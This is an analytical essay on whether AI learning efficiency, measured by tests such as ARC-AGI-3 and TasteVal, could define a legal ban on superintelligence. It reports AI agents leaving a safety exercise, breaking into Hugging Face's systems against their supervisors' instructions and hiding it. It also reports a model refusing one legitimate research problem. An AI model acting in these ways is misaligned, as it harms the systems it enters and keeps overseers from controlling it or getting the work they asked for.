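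When Chollet introduced the first ARC test, he hoped that a system able to solve it at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, partly because it would start from the same basic knowledge as people. He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to broad mental abilities. He also listed among the test's weaknesses that it had not been shown to predict anything else.

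A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, probably with abilities that would help in learning other things. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines, because a chess program can reach the same level without being able to learn anything else. A machine that learns unfamiliar games quickly could be equally specialized, and only tests on other kinds of learning can show whether it is.

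## Is learning ability itself uneven?

Psychologists have studied since the 1930s whether people who learn one thing quickly also learn others quickly, and their results are mixed. The evidence on AI systems is much newer. The human studies also matter because lawmakers who want to compare machines with people need to know whether there is a typical human rate of learning.

### Quick and slow learners

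In 1946 the psychologist Herbert Woodrow reviewed experiments in which people practised simple tasks. He found that intelligence scores had little to do with how much people improved, and that people who gained a lot on one task did not reliably gain a lot on another. He concluded that intelligence is not the same as the ability to learn.

Gains are a poor measure of learning, however, because someone who scores 90 out of 100 on the first day can't gain more than 10 points, and chance affects both the first score and the last. The link between IQ and learning looks stronger when researchers count the tries a learner needs to reach a fixed standard, which is close to the method Chollet recommends. *Which is the stronger correlate of school learning?* used this count with 153 pupils in grades four to six, who learned short units from six school subjects. The number of tries correlated with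 IQ at between 0.50 and 0.69, so the two shared between a quarter and a half of their variation. The correlation with school achievement was higher, at 0.85 to 0.89. Some of that correlation may come from prior knowledge, since a pupil who already knows half the unit needs fewer tries and also does better in school tests.

Another approach is to measure learning within a single test. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* split scores on a reasoning test into a part that reflects learning during the test and a part that stays constant. The learning part better predicted results in mathematics and verbal subjects. ARC-AGI-3 applies a similar idea by giving more weight to later levels.

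Unlike people, mice have no schooling that could confound tests of learning ability. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes an experiment in which 56 mice learned five things, including which smell to follow and how to find their way around. Mice that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single common factor explained 38% of the differences between animals. This is evidence for a general learning ability, but the other 62% reflects abilities specific to one or a few tasks and measurement error. The researchers chose a genetically varied strain to bring out differences, so the common factor might explain less in a more uniform group.

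### The "astonishing regularity"

A much larger study suggests that people hardly differ in learning speed. Ken Koedinger and colleagues published *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023. They used 27 datasets from tutoring software, online courses and educational games, in which nearly 7,000 students made 1.3 million attempts at exercises. The students ranged from elementary school to college, and the subjects included mathematics, languages and computer science.

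*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model of the odds that a student answers correctly. The model gives each student and each skill a starting level and a rate of improvement. A typical student gets 65% of answers right at the start, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1. Each further attempt raises those odds by about 9%, and the student needs about seven attempts at a skill to reach 80%.

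Students' starting knowledge varied widely. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one at the 75th percentile needed about four. But a student at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed eight attempts, and one at the 75th needed seven. In The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, Koedinger said that students start and finish in different places but are "making progress at the same rates".

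Later work found the same pattern. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, who work for Carnegie Learning, confirmed it with more than 15,000 students who used the company's mathematics tutor, MATHia. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course. Students' initial knowledge varied widely, but how fast they learned the more mathematical topics hardly depended on their preparation in mathematics.

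If this is right, Aguirre's objection that people vary too much for there to be one "human level" applies to skill but much less to learning. A regulator could then measure how fast a fairly small group learns a task and treat that as the human rate for the task.

### How similar are the rates?

LA School Report's *Are there really ‘fast’ & ‘slow’ learners?* describes an online "outcry of disbelief" at the finding. One objection, from Skycak's *Critique of Paper*, is that the method assumes students learn nothing from the lesson before the exercises. A student who understands the explanation immediately gets most of the first exercises right, so the model records good starting knowledge rather than fast learning. This seems a serious problem, because understanding explanations quickly is much of what people mean by being a quick learner.

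Lee and colleagues raised a different problem. They refitted the model to 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original results. Then, in the 20 datasets where this was useful, they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The spread in starting knowledge barely changed, but the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%.

They suggest several reasons without choosing between them. People improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to 100 attempts is flatter than one fitted to the first ten. A few long records also dominate the data. In one dataset, 16% of the records supplied 80% of the attempts. Tutoring software often moves students on once they have mastered a skill, so the long records come disproportionately from struggling students.

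Lee and colleagues' medians allow a rough estimate of how much faster a student at the 75th percentile learns than one at the 25th:

| Measure of the spread | Ratio of the two learning rates |
|---|---|
| Koedinger and colleagues' summary, all attempts | 1.2 |
| Same model, corrected for sparse data, all attempts | 1.5 |
| Same model, corrected for sparse data, first ten attempts | 1.8 |

The correction is needed because the model pulls estimates for students with few attempts toward the average, which makes students look more alike than they are. *Learning Rate Differences Exist* argues that the true gap is about twofold and that even this is an underestimate. The ratio of 1.8 in the last row is close to that figure, and that row is the most relevant to a test of sample efficiency, which is about the first few attempts. Still, 1.8 is small compared with the differences between AI systems.

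### The human rate depends on the task

In the same data, learning rates varied four to seven times as much between skills as between students, depending on whether one applies the correction for sparse data. A law would therefore need a human baseline for each task, as ARC-AGI-3 has for each level, rather than a single figure for everything.

The similarity between people may also depend on good teaching. Koedinger's students had exercises designed to teach them, with feedback on each attempt. In ARC-AGI-3, where players get no instructions, people differ widely. ARC Prize lists ten attempts at the game ka59, in which three players finished all seven levels and three didn't finish the first. It gives results by game rather than by person, so we can't tell whether the same people did well in every game. People's scores also vary on the grid puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati,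 Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average person who took ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%.

People also differ in how long they remember what they have learned. *Estimating time-related decline from mathematics platform logs* estimated forgetting rates for 2,108 people learning mathematics online. The rate at the 75th percentile was 33 times the rate at the 25th. These individual estimates are noisy, and a few hit the highest value the method allowed, so the true spread is probably smaller. Still, two students who master a skill in seven attempts may remember very different amounts of it a month later. Most measures of learning efficiency, including ARC-AGI-3, miss this difference because they stop counting when the learner succeeds.

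Biology gives a reason to expect learning ability to be somewhat uneven. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* notes that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, but that the brain uses partly separate systems for different kinds of memory. How fast a person learns a list of facts may therefore not predict how fast they learn to ride a bicycle.

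### What makes a learner fast

A learner can make faster progress in several ways, which helps explain why a machine might learn one task quickly and another slowly. *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes three: gathering more experience in the same time, getting more insight from each observation, and choosing better experiments.

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 give the solver a few examples, so they test only how much it learns from each one. In ARC-AGI-3, the player also has to decide what to try. An AI company can increase the amount of experience just by running more copies of a model, without improving how much the model learns from each experience or how well it chooses what to try.

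### Learning by experiment

TasteVal, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, tests how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results. It has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train on them.

The model under test acts as the researcher and only describes experiments in words. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. It does this for every contestant, human or machine, so differences in programming skill should not affect the result. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, spread over at most 120 hours. The researcher sees a score for each proposed solution, and the final result comes from separate, hidden test data.

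Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The "expert" in the results therefore combines the best attempt at each of eight problems, which makes it a stronger baseline than a typical researcher.

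They measure efficiency by time on the chip. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. Averaged over the other seven, it was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient.

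Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final solutions has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. Part of the difference may arise because progress on a research problem slows as more time is spent on it. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.96 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is 5% better at every point passes 1.00 by 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient although its solutions are only slightly better.

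### Uneven within one field

The average is 2.3, but Jaffe and Sherburn report that a model's efficiency on one problem is often tens or hundreds of times its efficiency on another. They average by multiplying the results and taking a root, so a model that was 20 times as efficient as the experts on half the problems and needed nearly four times as much computing as they did on the other half would also average 2.3. Some of the variation is chance, because the baseline for each problem comes from a single human attempt. But learning still looks strikingly uneven for problems that all belong to AI research, run on one chip and have a clear score.

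The models' methods also had weaknesses. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results vary by chance, and the experts then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through, whereas people's experiments usually tested a single change. Recent models' attempts do keep improving for longer, though. 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still got better after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

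AI has done less well at other parts of a researcher's job. In August 2026 the best model on TASTE, the test of choosing between safety research proposals, agreed with experienced researchers less often than another researcher would. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write the 92 pairs of proposals, so the result is weak evidence of how people judge one another's ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind them on concrete approaches. This scoring favors conventional ideas, because an excellent proposal that nobody pursued would count as a miss. Neither test measures learning over time, but a system that learns quickly from experiments it has chosen still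 needs somebody to choose the problem.

### How research differs from a new game

TasteVal and ARC-AGI-3 both reward a learner for needing few trials, but ARC Prize tries to keep prior knowledge out of its test, while TasteVal assumes it. TasteVal's experts were specialists, and its models had read much of the published research on machine learning. Chollet's formula would deduct heavily for this prior knowledge from both the experts' and the models' scores.

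The solutions show that the contestants relied heavily on what they already knew. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 solutions from 18 models, and it found none with an important component that was new to the literature. The better solutions mostly combined known methods, and so did the experts' solutions. Of the experts' solutions, 72% were combinations, 20% were existing recipes with adjusted settings, and 8% changed a known method in some important way. A test that gives each contestant 40 hours on one chip therefore doesn't show that people invent new methods and models don't.

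Learning efficiency may also depend on clear feedback. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version that hid the scoring rule and the scores. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never tried the harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with people. If the drop is real, a threshold based on tasks with clear scores would overstate how fast a system learns in work where nobody knows exactly what counts as success.

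A test could reduce the role of prior knowledge by using invented science. *An AI Scientist benchmark*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes such a test. An AI explores simple virtual worlds that borrow ideas from physics, biology and chemistry but obey completely different laws, and must work out those laws by experiment.

As in ARC-AGI-3, a model in TasteVal can think between trials with no penalty other than the time limit. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5 to keep thinking instead of waiting for results, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, at 53% greater total cost, but the gain was within the range of chance. Knowledge can also replace trials, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result has less need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this predictive ability separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173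 experiments. The newest models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the best that random variation would allow.

In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra cost about 26 times as much per game as a human participant. In TasteVal, however, a run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A law that measured learning efficiency in dollars instead of trials would therefore class AI as inefficient at learning games and very efficient at learning in AI research.

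### The same model on different tasks

Comparing one model's results across tasks is the most direct way to see whether machines learn some kinds of task more efficiently than others. On those four TasteVal problems, which called for experiments that few people could design, Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts when scores were visible. But in July 2026 it scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that need no special knowledge, where 100% is roughly the level of an ordinary person who completes them.

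The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because ARC-AGI-3's squared score heavily penalizes even moderate inefficiency, and Claude Opus 5 might have done much better with the memory features that later raised GPT-6 Astra's score. But needing the right harness is itself a kind of unevenness, since a model that learns well only when its notes are in the right form will learn some real jobs quickly and others slowly.

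Nor can anyone put results from different fields on one scale, because researchers count different things:

| Task | AI system | Result | Experience counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game Dota 2 | OpenAI Five (2019) | Beat top players | 45,000 years of play |
| Click-and-drag spatial puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B after extra training (2026) | 33.1% solved, against 94.1% for people | 55,000 worked solutions |
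| ARC-AGI-3 games | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About half the human baseline's moves per level | Moves |
| AI research experiments | Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | 2.3 times as efficient as experts | Hours on one chip |

Much of the apparent jump in learning efficiency between the first two rows and the last two arises because only the first two count training.

### Few trials, enormous training

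The difference is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-2. A solver seems to learn each rule from very few examples, but Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples to score 24%. They conclude that AI reasoning is still tied to the knowledge a system gained in training.

Their survey, which describes the field as of February 2026, shows the risk of calling any weakness permanent. Every type of system they examined scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, which they took as a sign of fundamental limits in combining several rules. By November 2026 the leading models scored above 95% on both. The models may have learned to combine rules in general, or they may have practised on many more puzzles of this kind. In either case, a regulator who had relied on the gap would have seen it close in less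 than a year.

Language is a more extreme case. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for researchers, uses that estimate to limit how much text they can train a language model on. Meta trained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 100,000 times as much language as the child heard. The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways, since the child also sees and touches things and talks to people, and Llama 3 learned more facts, computer code and languages than any child knows. Even so, it is hard to call such training efficient by human standards.

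Once trained, the model can often pick up a new format or rule from a few examples. It may learn faster than a person if measurement starts after training, but it learns far more slowly if training is included. Counting childhood or evolution likewise makes human learning look slower. The choice of starting point matters more to a threshold than any of the differences between puzzles and games, because changing it could reverse the result for every large model at once.

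### Does learning rise with general ability?

If machines had one general learning ability, models that are better overall should also learn more efficiently. TasteVal offers some evidence that they do. Jaffe and Sherburn compared its results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the two were closely correlated.

The relationship changed in December 2025, however. Efficiency on TasteVal had been doubling with every 15.7 points on the index, but since then it has doubled with every 4.6. A gain of ten points used to make a model about 1.6 times as efficient, and now makes it about 4.5 times as efficient. A prediction made in 2025 from the general index would have badly underestimated the learning efficiency of 2026 models.

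A close correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems when the models come from different years. AI has improved at nearly everything since 2023, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together, even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary both grow with age, but taller ten-year-olds don't necessarily know more words than shorter ones.

A better test would compare how fast models learn many different kinds of task, using models released at about the same time with similar general scores. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, which is a very small comparison of this kind, though their harnesses may have differed. A larger study would resemble the one with mice, but 56 independent models would be hard to find. The 20 models in TasteVal include many successive versions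 from the same few companies, and models from one company are likely to share training data and methods. If they all learn the same things slowly, that may reflect the company's choices more than machine learning in general.

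## Does fast learning track the danger a ban is meant to prevent?

People who want to ban superintelligence mainly fear that humanity will lose control of it. A learning threshold addresses that fear only if most of the systems above it could cause such a loss and most of those below it could not. Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* when it bans harmless things and *under-inclusive* when it allows harmful ones. Most rules are a little of both. A speed limit, for example, forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving.

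### How fast learning could lead to harm

A safety test before release shows what a system can do on the day of the test. Suppose a system becomes dangerous once its hacking skill reaches 100 points, and a regulator tests every system once a year. A slow learner gains 2 points a month, or 24 between tests, so the regulator can leave it alone as long as it scores below 76. A fast learner that gains 20 points a month could go from zero to 100 in five months, so even a score of zero would not show that it will stay safe until the next test.

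Real skills rarely grow in a straight line, but a test result still goes out of date sooner when the system learns faster. This is probably the best reason to measure learning, though the regulator in the example needs to measure skill as well.

A model whose weights stay fixed after release can learn less, but it can still use whatever its harness saves, such as notes on earlier work. Other models can read those notes too. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the 25 public games and wrote manuals for other agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from a different company, then scored 96.42% using those manuals.

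Anyone can study the public games in advance, so neither score is strong evidence of how well a system learns an unfamiliar game. But the result shows that one system can quickly pass what it has learned to another. If one copy of a model found a way around a security measure, thousands of copies could have the method the same day. A regulator who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash by itself would measure how well it explores a game but not how well it plays with a manual.

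A fast learner might also cope with obstacles that nobody prepared it for. As a small example, in the maze game with guards, GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program for finding its way and later added one that compared its predictions with what happened. A system that could do the same inside a real computer network might get past defenses that its developer never trained it to beat.

ARC Prize saw no evidence that the model tried to break out of the closed environment where it ran this code. A learning test measures how well a system can work around obstacles, but the danger also depends on which ones it tries to work around.

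In AI research, fast learning may be a danger in its own right. A system that learns more from each experiment than human researchers do could help build a stronger successor, which could then do the same. That makes TasteVal's experiments more relevant to a ban than any puzzle, although its tasks are far smaller than building a new leading model.

### Puzzle solvers that threaten no one

Small programs built for ARC-AGI are the clearest candidates for over-inclusion. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises a draft of its answer. It solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. DeepSeek R1, a language model with almost 100,000 times as many parameters, scored 15.8%.

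DeepSeek R1 can write software and answer questions about chemistry, while the Tiny Recursive Model solves grid puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, and the design that solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes. If a law in 2025 had banned every system that scored above 40% on ARC-AGI-1, it would have banned the Tiny Recursive Model and allowed both DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0%. It would also have banned Grok 4, a general-purpose model that scored 66.7%.

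NVIDIA won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with a 4-billion-parameter model, which is small for a language model. Chollet and colleagues put its running cost at 20 cents per puzzle. A year later, according to Faisal, a model with about a fiftieth as many parameters scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for a short program that fits the examples, and takes 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.

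| System | Size | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million parameters | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| NVIDIA's winning entry (2025) | 4 billion parameters | – | 24.0% |
| AlexNot (2026) | No neural network | – | 13.3% |
| Small model trained from scratch (2026) | 76 million parameters | – | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, for comparison | 671 billion parameters | 15.8% | 1.3% |

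The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small gaps between them mean little. None of these systems reached the average person's score of 60%, so a limit at that level would have left them all legal. But it would have banned the winner of the 2026 competition, which scored 91.25% and also runs offline, though there is no obvious reason to think a contest entry for solving grid puzzles is dangerous.

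A ban that covered such programs would also be very hard to enforce. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a small network trained from scratch matched the Tiny Recursive Model's score after an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centers, but they can't watch every computer with a card like that.

### Are the specialists really fast learners?

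One reply is that these programs don't learn as fast as their scores suggest, so a better test would exempt them. The Tiny Recursive Model gives each puzzle a label made of numbers, which it adjusts during training. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the labels in a public version of the model. It solved 40% of the puzzles with the correct labels but none with blank or random ones, although the grids had not changed.

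Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the network may use each label to retrieve a procedure it has stored for that puzzle, though they did not examine the network's internals to confirm this. Either way, the network seems unable to attempt a new puzzle without a label prepared for it. The 40% score also came from a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, while a single attempt at the original scored 29%.

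Before the contest, larger models did the difficult reasoning and produced a large collection of artificial puzzles to train the small model in NVIDIA's entry. During the contest, the small model trained briefly on the few examples given with each new puzzle. According to NVIDIA, the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". Much of the entry's apparent ability to learn from a few examples therefore came from the work done before the contest.

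A threshold based on ARC-AGI-3 would exempt the Tiny Recursive Model, which outputs a single finished grid and cannot choose moves in a game. It would not exempt every specialized system, since Tufa Labs' offline entry scored 72.56% on the competition's private games.

A deduction for prior knowledge, as in Chollet's formula, would make matters worse, because it would lower the scores of large commercial models far more than those of small programs. The knowledge that lowers a large model's score may be what makes the model useful to an attacker. Averaging over a wide scope of tasks would solve half of this problem by lowering the scores of small programs such as the Tiny Recursive Model, which would score zero on nearly everything, but it would not restore the points that the large models had lost.

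### Danger from skills already learned

A system that learns slowly can still be dangerous if its developer has already trained it for long enough. A developer could train a model on millions of simulated computer networks, much as OpenAI trained OpenAI Five on Dota 2. The model might then break into real networks on its first day of use. Chollet's formula excludes solutions a system already has, so a threshold based on it would not measure the skill that made the model dangerous.

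A model can be highly skilled and still score poorly on a test of learning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI says it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks of points and lines, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary, called that score scandalous for a model so strong at mathematics and programming.

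Part of the gap comes from the harness. In one public game, cd82, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's memory settings. Even with those settings, it averaged only 38.3% on the public games. Proving theorems is not dangerous in itself, but the case shows that a model can score low on a learning test and still have exceptional ability elsewhere.

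Supporters of a learning threshold can answer that regulators should test directly for skills such as hacking, and use the threshold for abilities that nobody has thought to test. That is sensible, but it means that a ban could not rely on the learning threshold alone.

### Three events of 2026

Comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores with real events gives a rough check. In early September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described the most serious of the three events considered here. More than a thousand OpenAI agents left a safety exercise and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it violated their supervisors' instructions.

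| Event | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, by July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems, before September | Unnamed OpenAI models | Published by August: 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a record of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 |
| 11 of 12 break-ins completed on AISI's simulated company network | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with the Provider Adapter |

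If the Hugging Face agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a ban on systems that match the human baseline would have allowed a model that took part in a serious break-in. But Axios names neither the models nor the date. The agents may have used an older model such as GPT-5.5, which scored below 1% in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Or they may have used an unreleased model close to GPT-6 Astra, which scored almost 100% in one harness. Depending on the model, the incident could be strong evidence against a learning threshold or mild evidence for one.

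One clear case would show that low-scoring systems can cause serious incidents, but three events cannot show how often they do or whether the risk rises with the score. Answering those questions would require counting the high-scoring systems that caused no trouble and the incidents that nobody reported. Even if scores and incidents rose together over time, that would prove little, because models improved at both games and hacking during 2026.

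The incident also involved many agents, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests one player at a time. A thousand agents that share what they find may get much further than you would expect from their individual scores. A high score on the games also would not have shown that the agents would ignore instructions and hide that they had done so.

### Banning the outcome instead

A law could define its ban by the outcome it is meant to prevent, prohibiting any AI able to disempower humanity. In principle, this would cover every system that people fear and no others. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a blog post from September 2025, objects that such a rule cannot take effect until the harm has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Laws on other risky activities apply before harm occurs. European data protection authorities, for example, can fine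 a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in.

The objection goes too far as stated, because a law can ban something for what it *could* do, just as engineers can close a bridge before it collapses. But engineers have studied many collapsed bridges and can calculate how much weight another will bear. Nobody has seen an AI disempower humanity, and nobody can safely test whether one could. A court would have to choose between experts who disagree, possibly while the developer continued training. A ban on AI that could disempower humanity would therefore still need a measurable sign of that ability.

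The lawyer proposes banning measurable precursors, as arms control does. The post cites 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, though the first two are benchmarks for inspectors rather than legal limits. Possible precursors for AI, offered only as illustrations, include the ability to copy itself without help, to gather resources on a large scale, and to deceive people systematically. The post warns that if specialists don't define the thresholds, policymakers will use whatever is easiest to measure, probably computing power.

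Learning efficiency is a worse precursor to regulate than plutonium. A nuclear bomb can't work without plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make and easy to weigh. An AI can be dangerous without learning quickly, and a program that does well on a learning test can cost less than a dollar to train. Learning efficiency is also further from the feared outcome than the ability to self-copy. Its advantage over a list of dangerous abilities is that it could cover a fast learner that might acquire an ability nobody thought to list.

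### Fast learning as one of two conditions

A law could ban only systems that both learn quickly and meet a second condition, such as being able to act for long periods without human help. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban would similarly cover a mind that is both smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

Adding a required condition to a ban can exempt systems but can't bring new ones under it. Suppose that 10 out of 100 systems are dangerous, and that a learning threshold bans 7 of those along with 20 harmless ones. If an autonomy condition then exempts 18 of those 20 harmless systems and one of the 7 dangerous ones, the law bans only 2 harmless systems instead of 20, but it misses 4 dangerous ones instead of 3. Requiring both conditions exempts the puzzle solvers, but it doesn't help catch models whose dangerous skills come from training. Covering those models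 would require a separate rule that applies however slowly a system learns.

The other obvious second condition is breadth, the ability to learn many kinds of task. It would exempt the Tiny Recursive Model, but it would also exempt a system that learned only AI research and learned it much faster than people. Such a system might be among the most dangerous. An autonomy condition seems better suited to a ban meant to prevent loss of control. It also exempts the Tiny Recursive Model, which produces a grid and stops, but it would cover an AI research system that could run its own experiments for weeks.

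But autonomy also depends on the tools, memory and other AIs a model can use. In TasteVal, for example, each model relied on a second AI to run its experiments. A developer could sell a model without tools or long-term memory, and a customer could add both in an afternoon. A regulator would therefore have to test each model with the most capable harness available, rather than the one the developer supplies.

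## What do laws and bills already say about learning?

None of the best-known AI laws, bills and treaty drafts bans systems according to how fast they learn. Several mention learning as part of a definition of AI in general, as one factor for a regulator to weigh, or as an addition to a performance test. One draft treaty comes closest to regulating learning efficiency, because it would restrict research into better ways of training AI.

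### Learning as part of what AI is

Congress defined AI in section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019, which set up AI research and development at the Department of Defense. The definition has five overlapping categories. One includes any system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". Others list learning along with planning, perception and communication.

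A system can meet this definition without learning, since it also covers systems that operate in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. The definition also sets no minimum learning speed, so it includes both a spam filter that improves slightly after a million messages and a system that learns a new job in a day. That breadth suits a research program, but a ban that used this definition as its threshold would prohibit the spam filter.

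The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft treaty with a very similar definition. A system can also count as AI under this draft because it performs tasks that require learning or because it learns from experience. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and that definition doesn't mention learning.

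Under the EU AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can count as AI even if it never learns after its release.

### One factor in European law

Learning matters more in the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model to be equivalent.

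Annex XIII lists seven criteria for such a designation, including the model's size, its training data and its number of users. Criterion (e), which covers benchmarks and other evaluations, mentions the number of tasks a model can do "without additional training" and, separately, its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". European law already distinguishes skill from learning. Invented system A from the first section would do better on the first measure, because it can already do 900 tasks, while system B would do better on the second, because it learns a new task every day.

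The Commission must take both into account, but the Annex doesn't specify how to weigh or measure them. "Adaptability" is also ambiguous. It may mean how well a model responds to more training, since the other phrase refers to tasks done without additional training. But it could also mean how well a model picks up a task from a few examples in a prompt, with its weights unchanged, and a model could be good at one of these and poor at the other.

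The presumption based on computation is much easier to apply, and no part of the procedure requires a test of learning. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or finding out that the model will reach it. It can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also use computation to decide which models count as general-purpose, with a rough threshold of 10^23 operations for models that can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

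### Would the EU's proposed tests measure learning?

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published studies by outside experts on how to classify models by their abilities instead. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose. The paper starts with 14 mental abilities and keeps four groups. One of these, "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction", covers generalizing from examples, learning from instructions or demonstrations, and building up knowledge.

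The test uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model rates how heavily each question draws on each ability. The examiner then sorts the questions by difficulty and finds the level at which the tested model gets half of them right. For example, a model that correctly answers 70% of the questions at level 3 of the learning domain, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5 scores 4 for learning. To keep other weaknesses from affecting the result, the examiner leaves out questions that are harder in another domain than in the one being scored.

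Despite its name, this domain mostly measures skill. Some questions, like those in ARC-AGI-1, require a model to learn from examples in the prompt. But the test doesn't compare the model before and after practice, or measure how much experience it needed. A model that trained on a thousand times as much text as another would get the same score if it answered the same questions correctly. Building up knowledge is even harder to test with separate questions, and Burden and colleagues left out memory, one of the original 14 abilities.

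The procedure includes a minimal learning requirement. Before testing, the examiner excludes any model that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks, and a few demonstrations count as instructions. This requirement would probably exclude the Tiny Recursive Model, which seems unable to attempt a puzzle without a label prepared in training. It wouldn't distinguish fast-learning language models from slow ones, since nearly all language models can take instructions.

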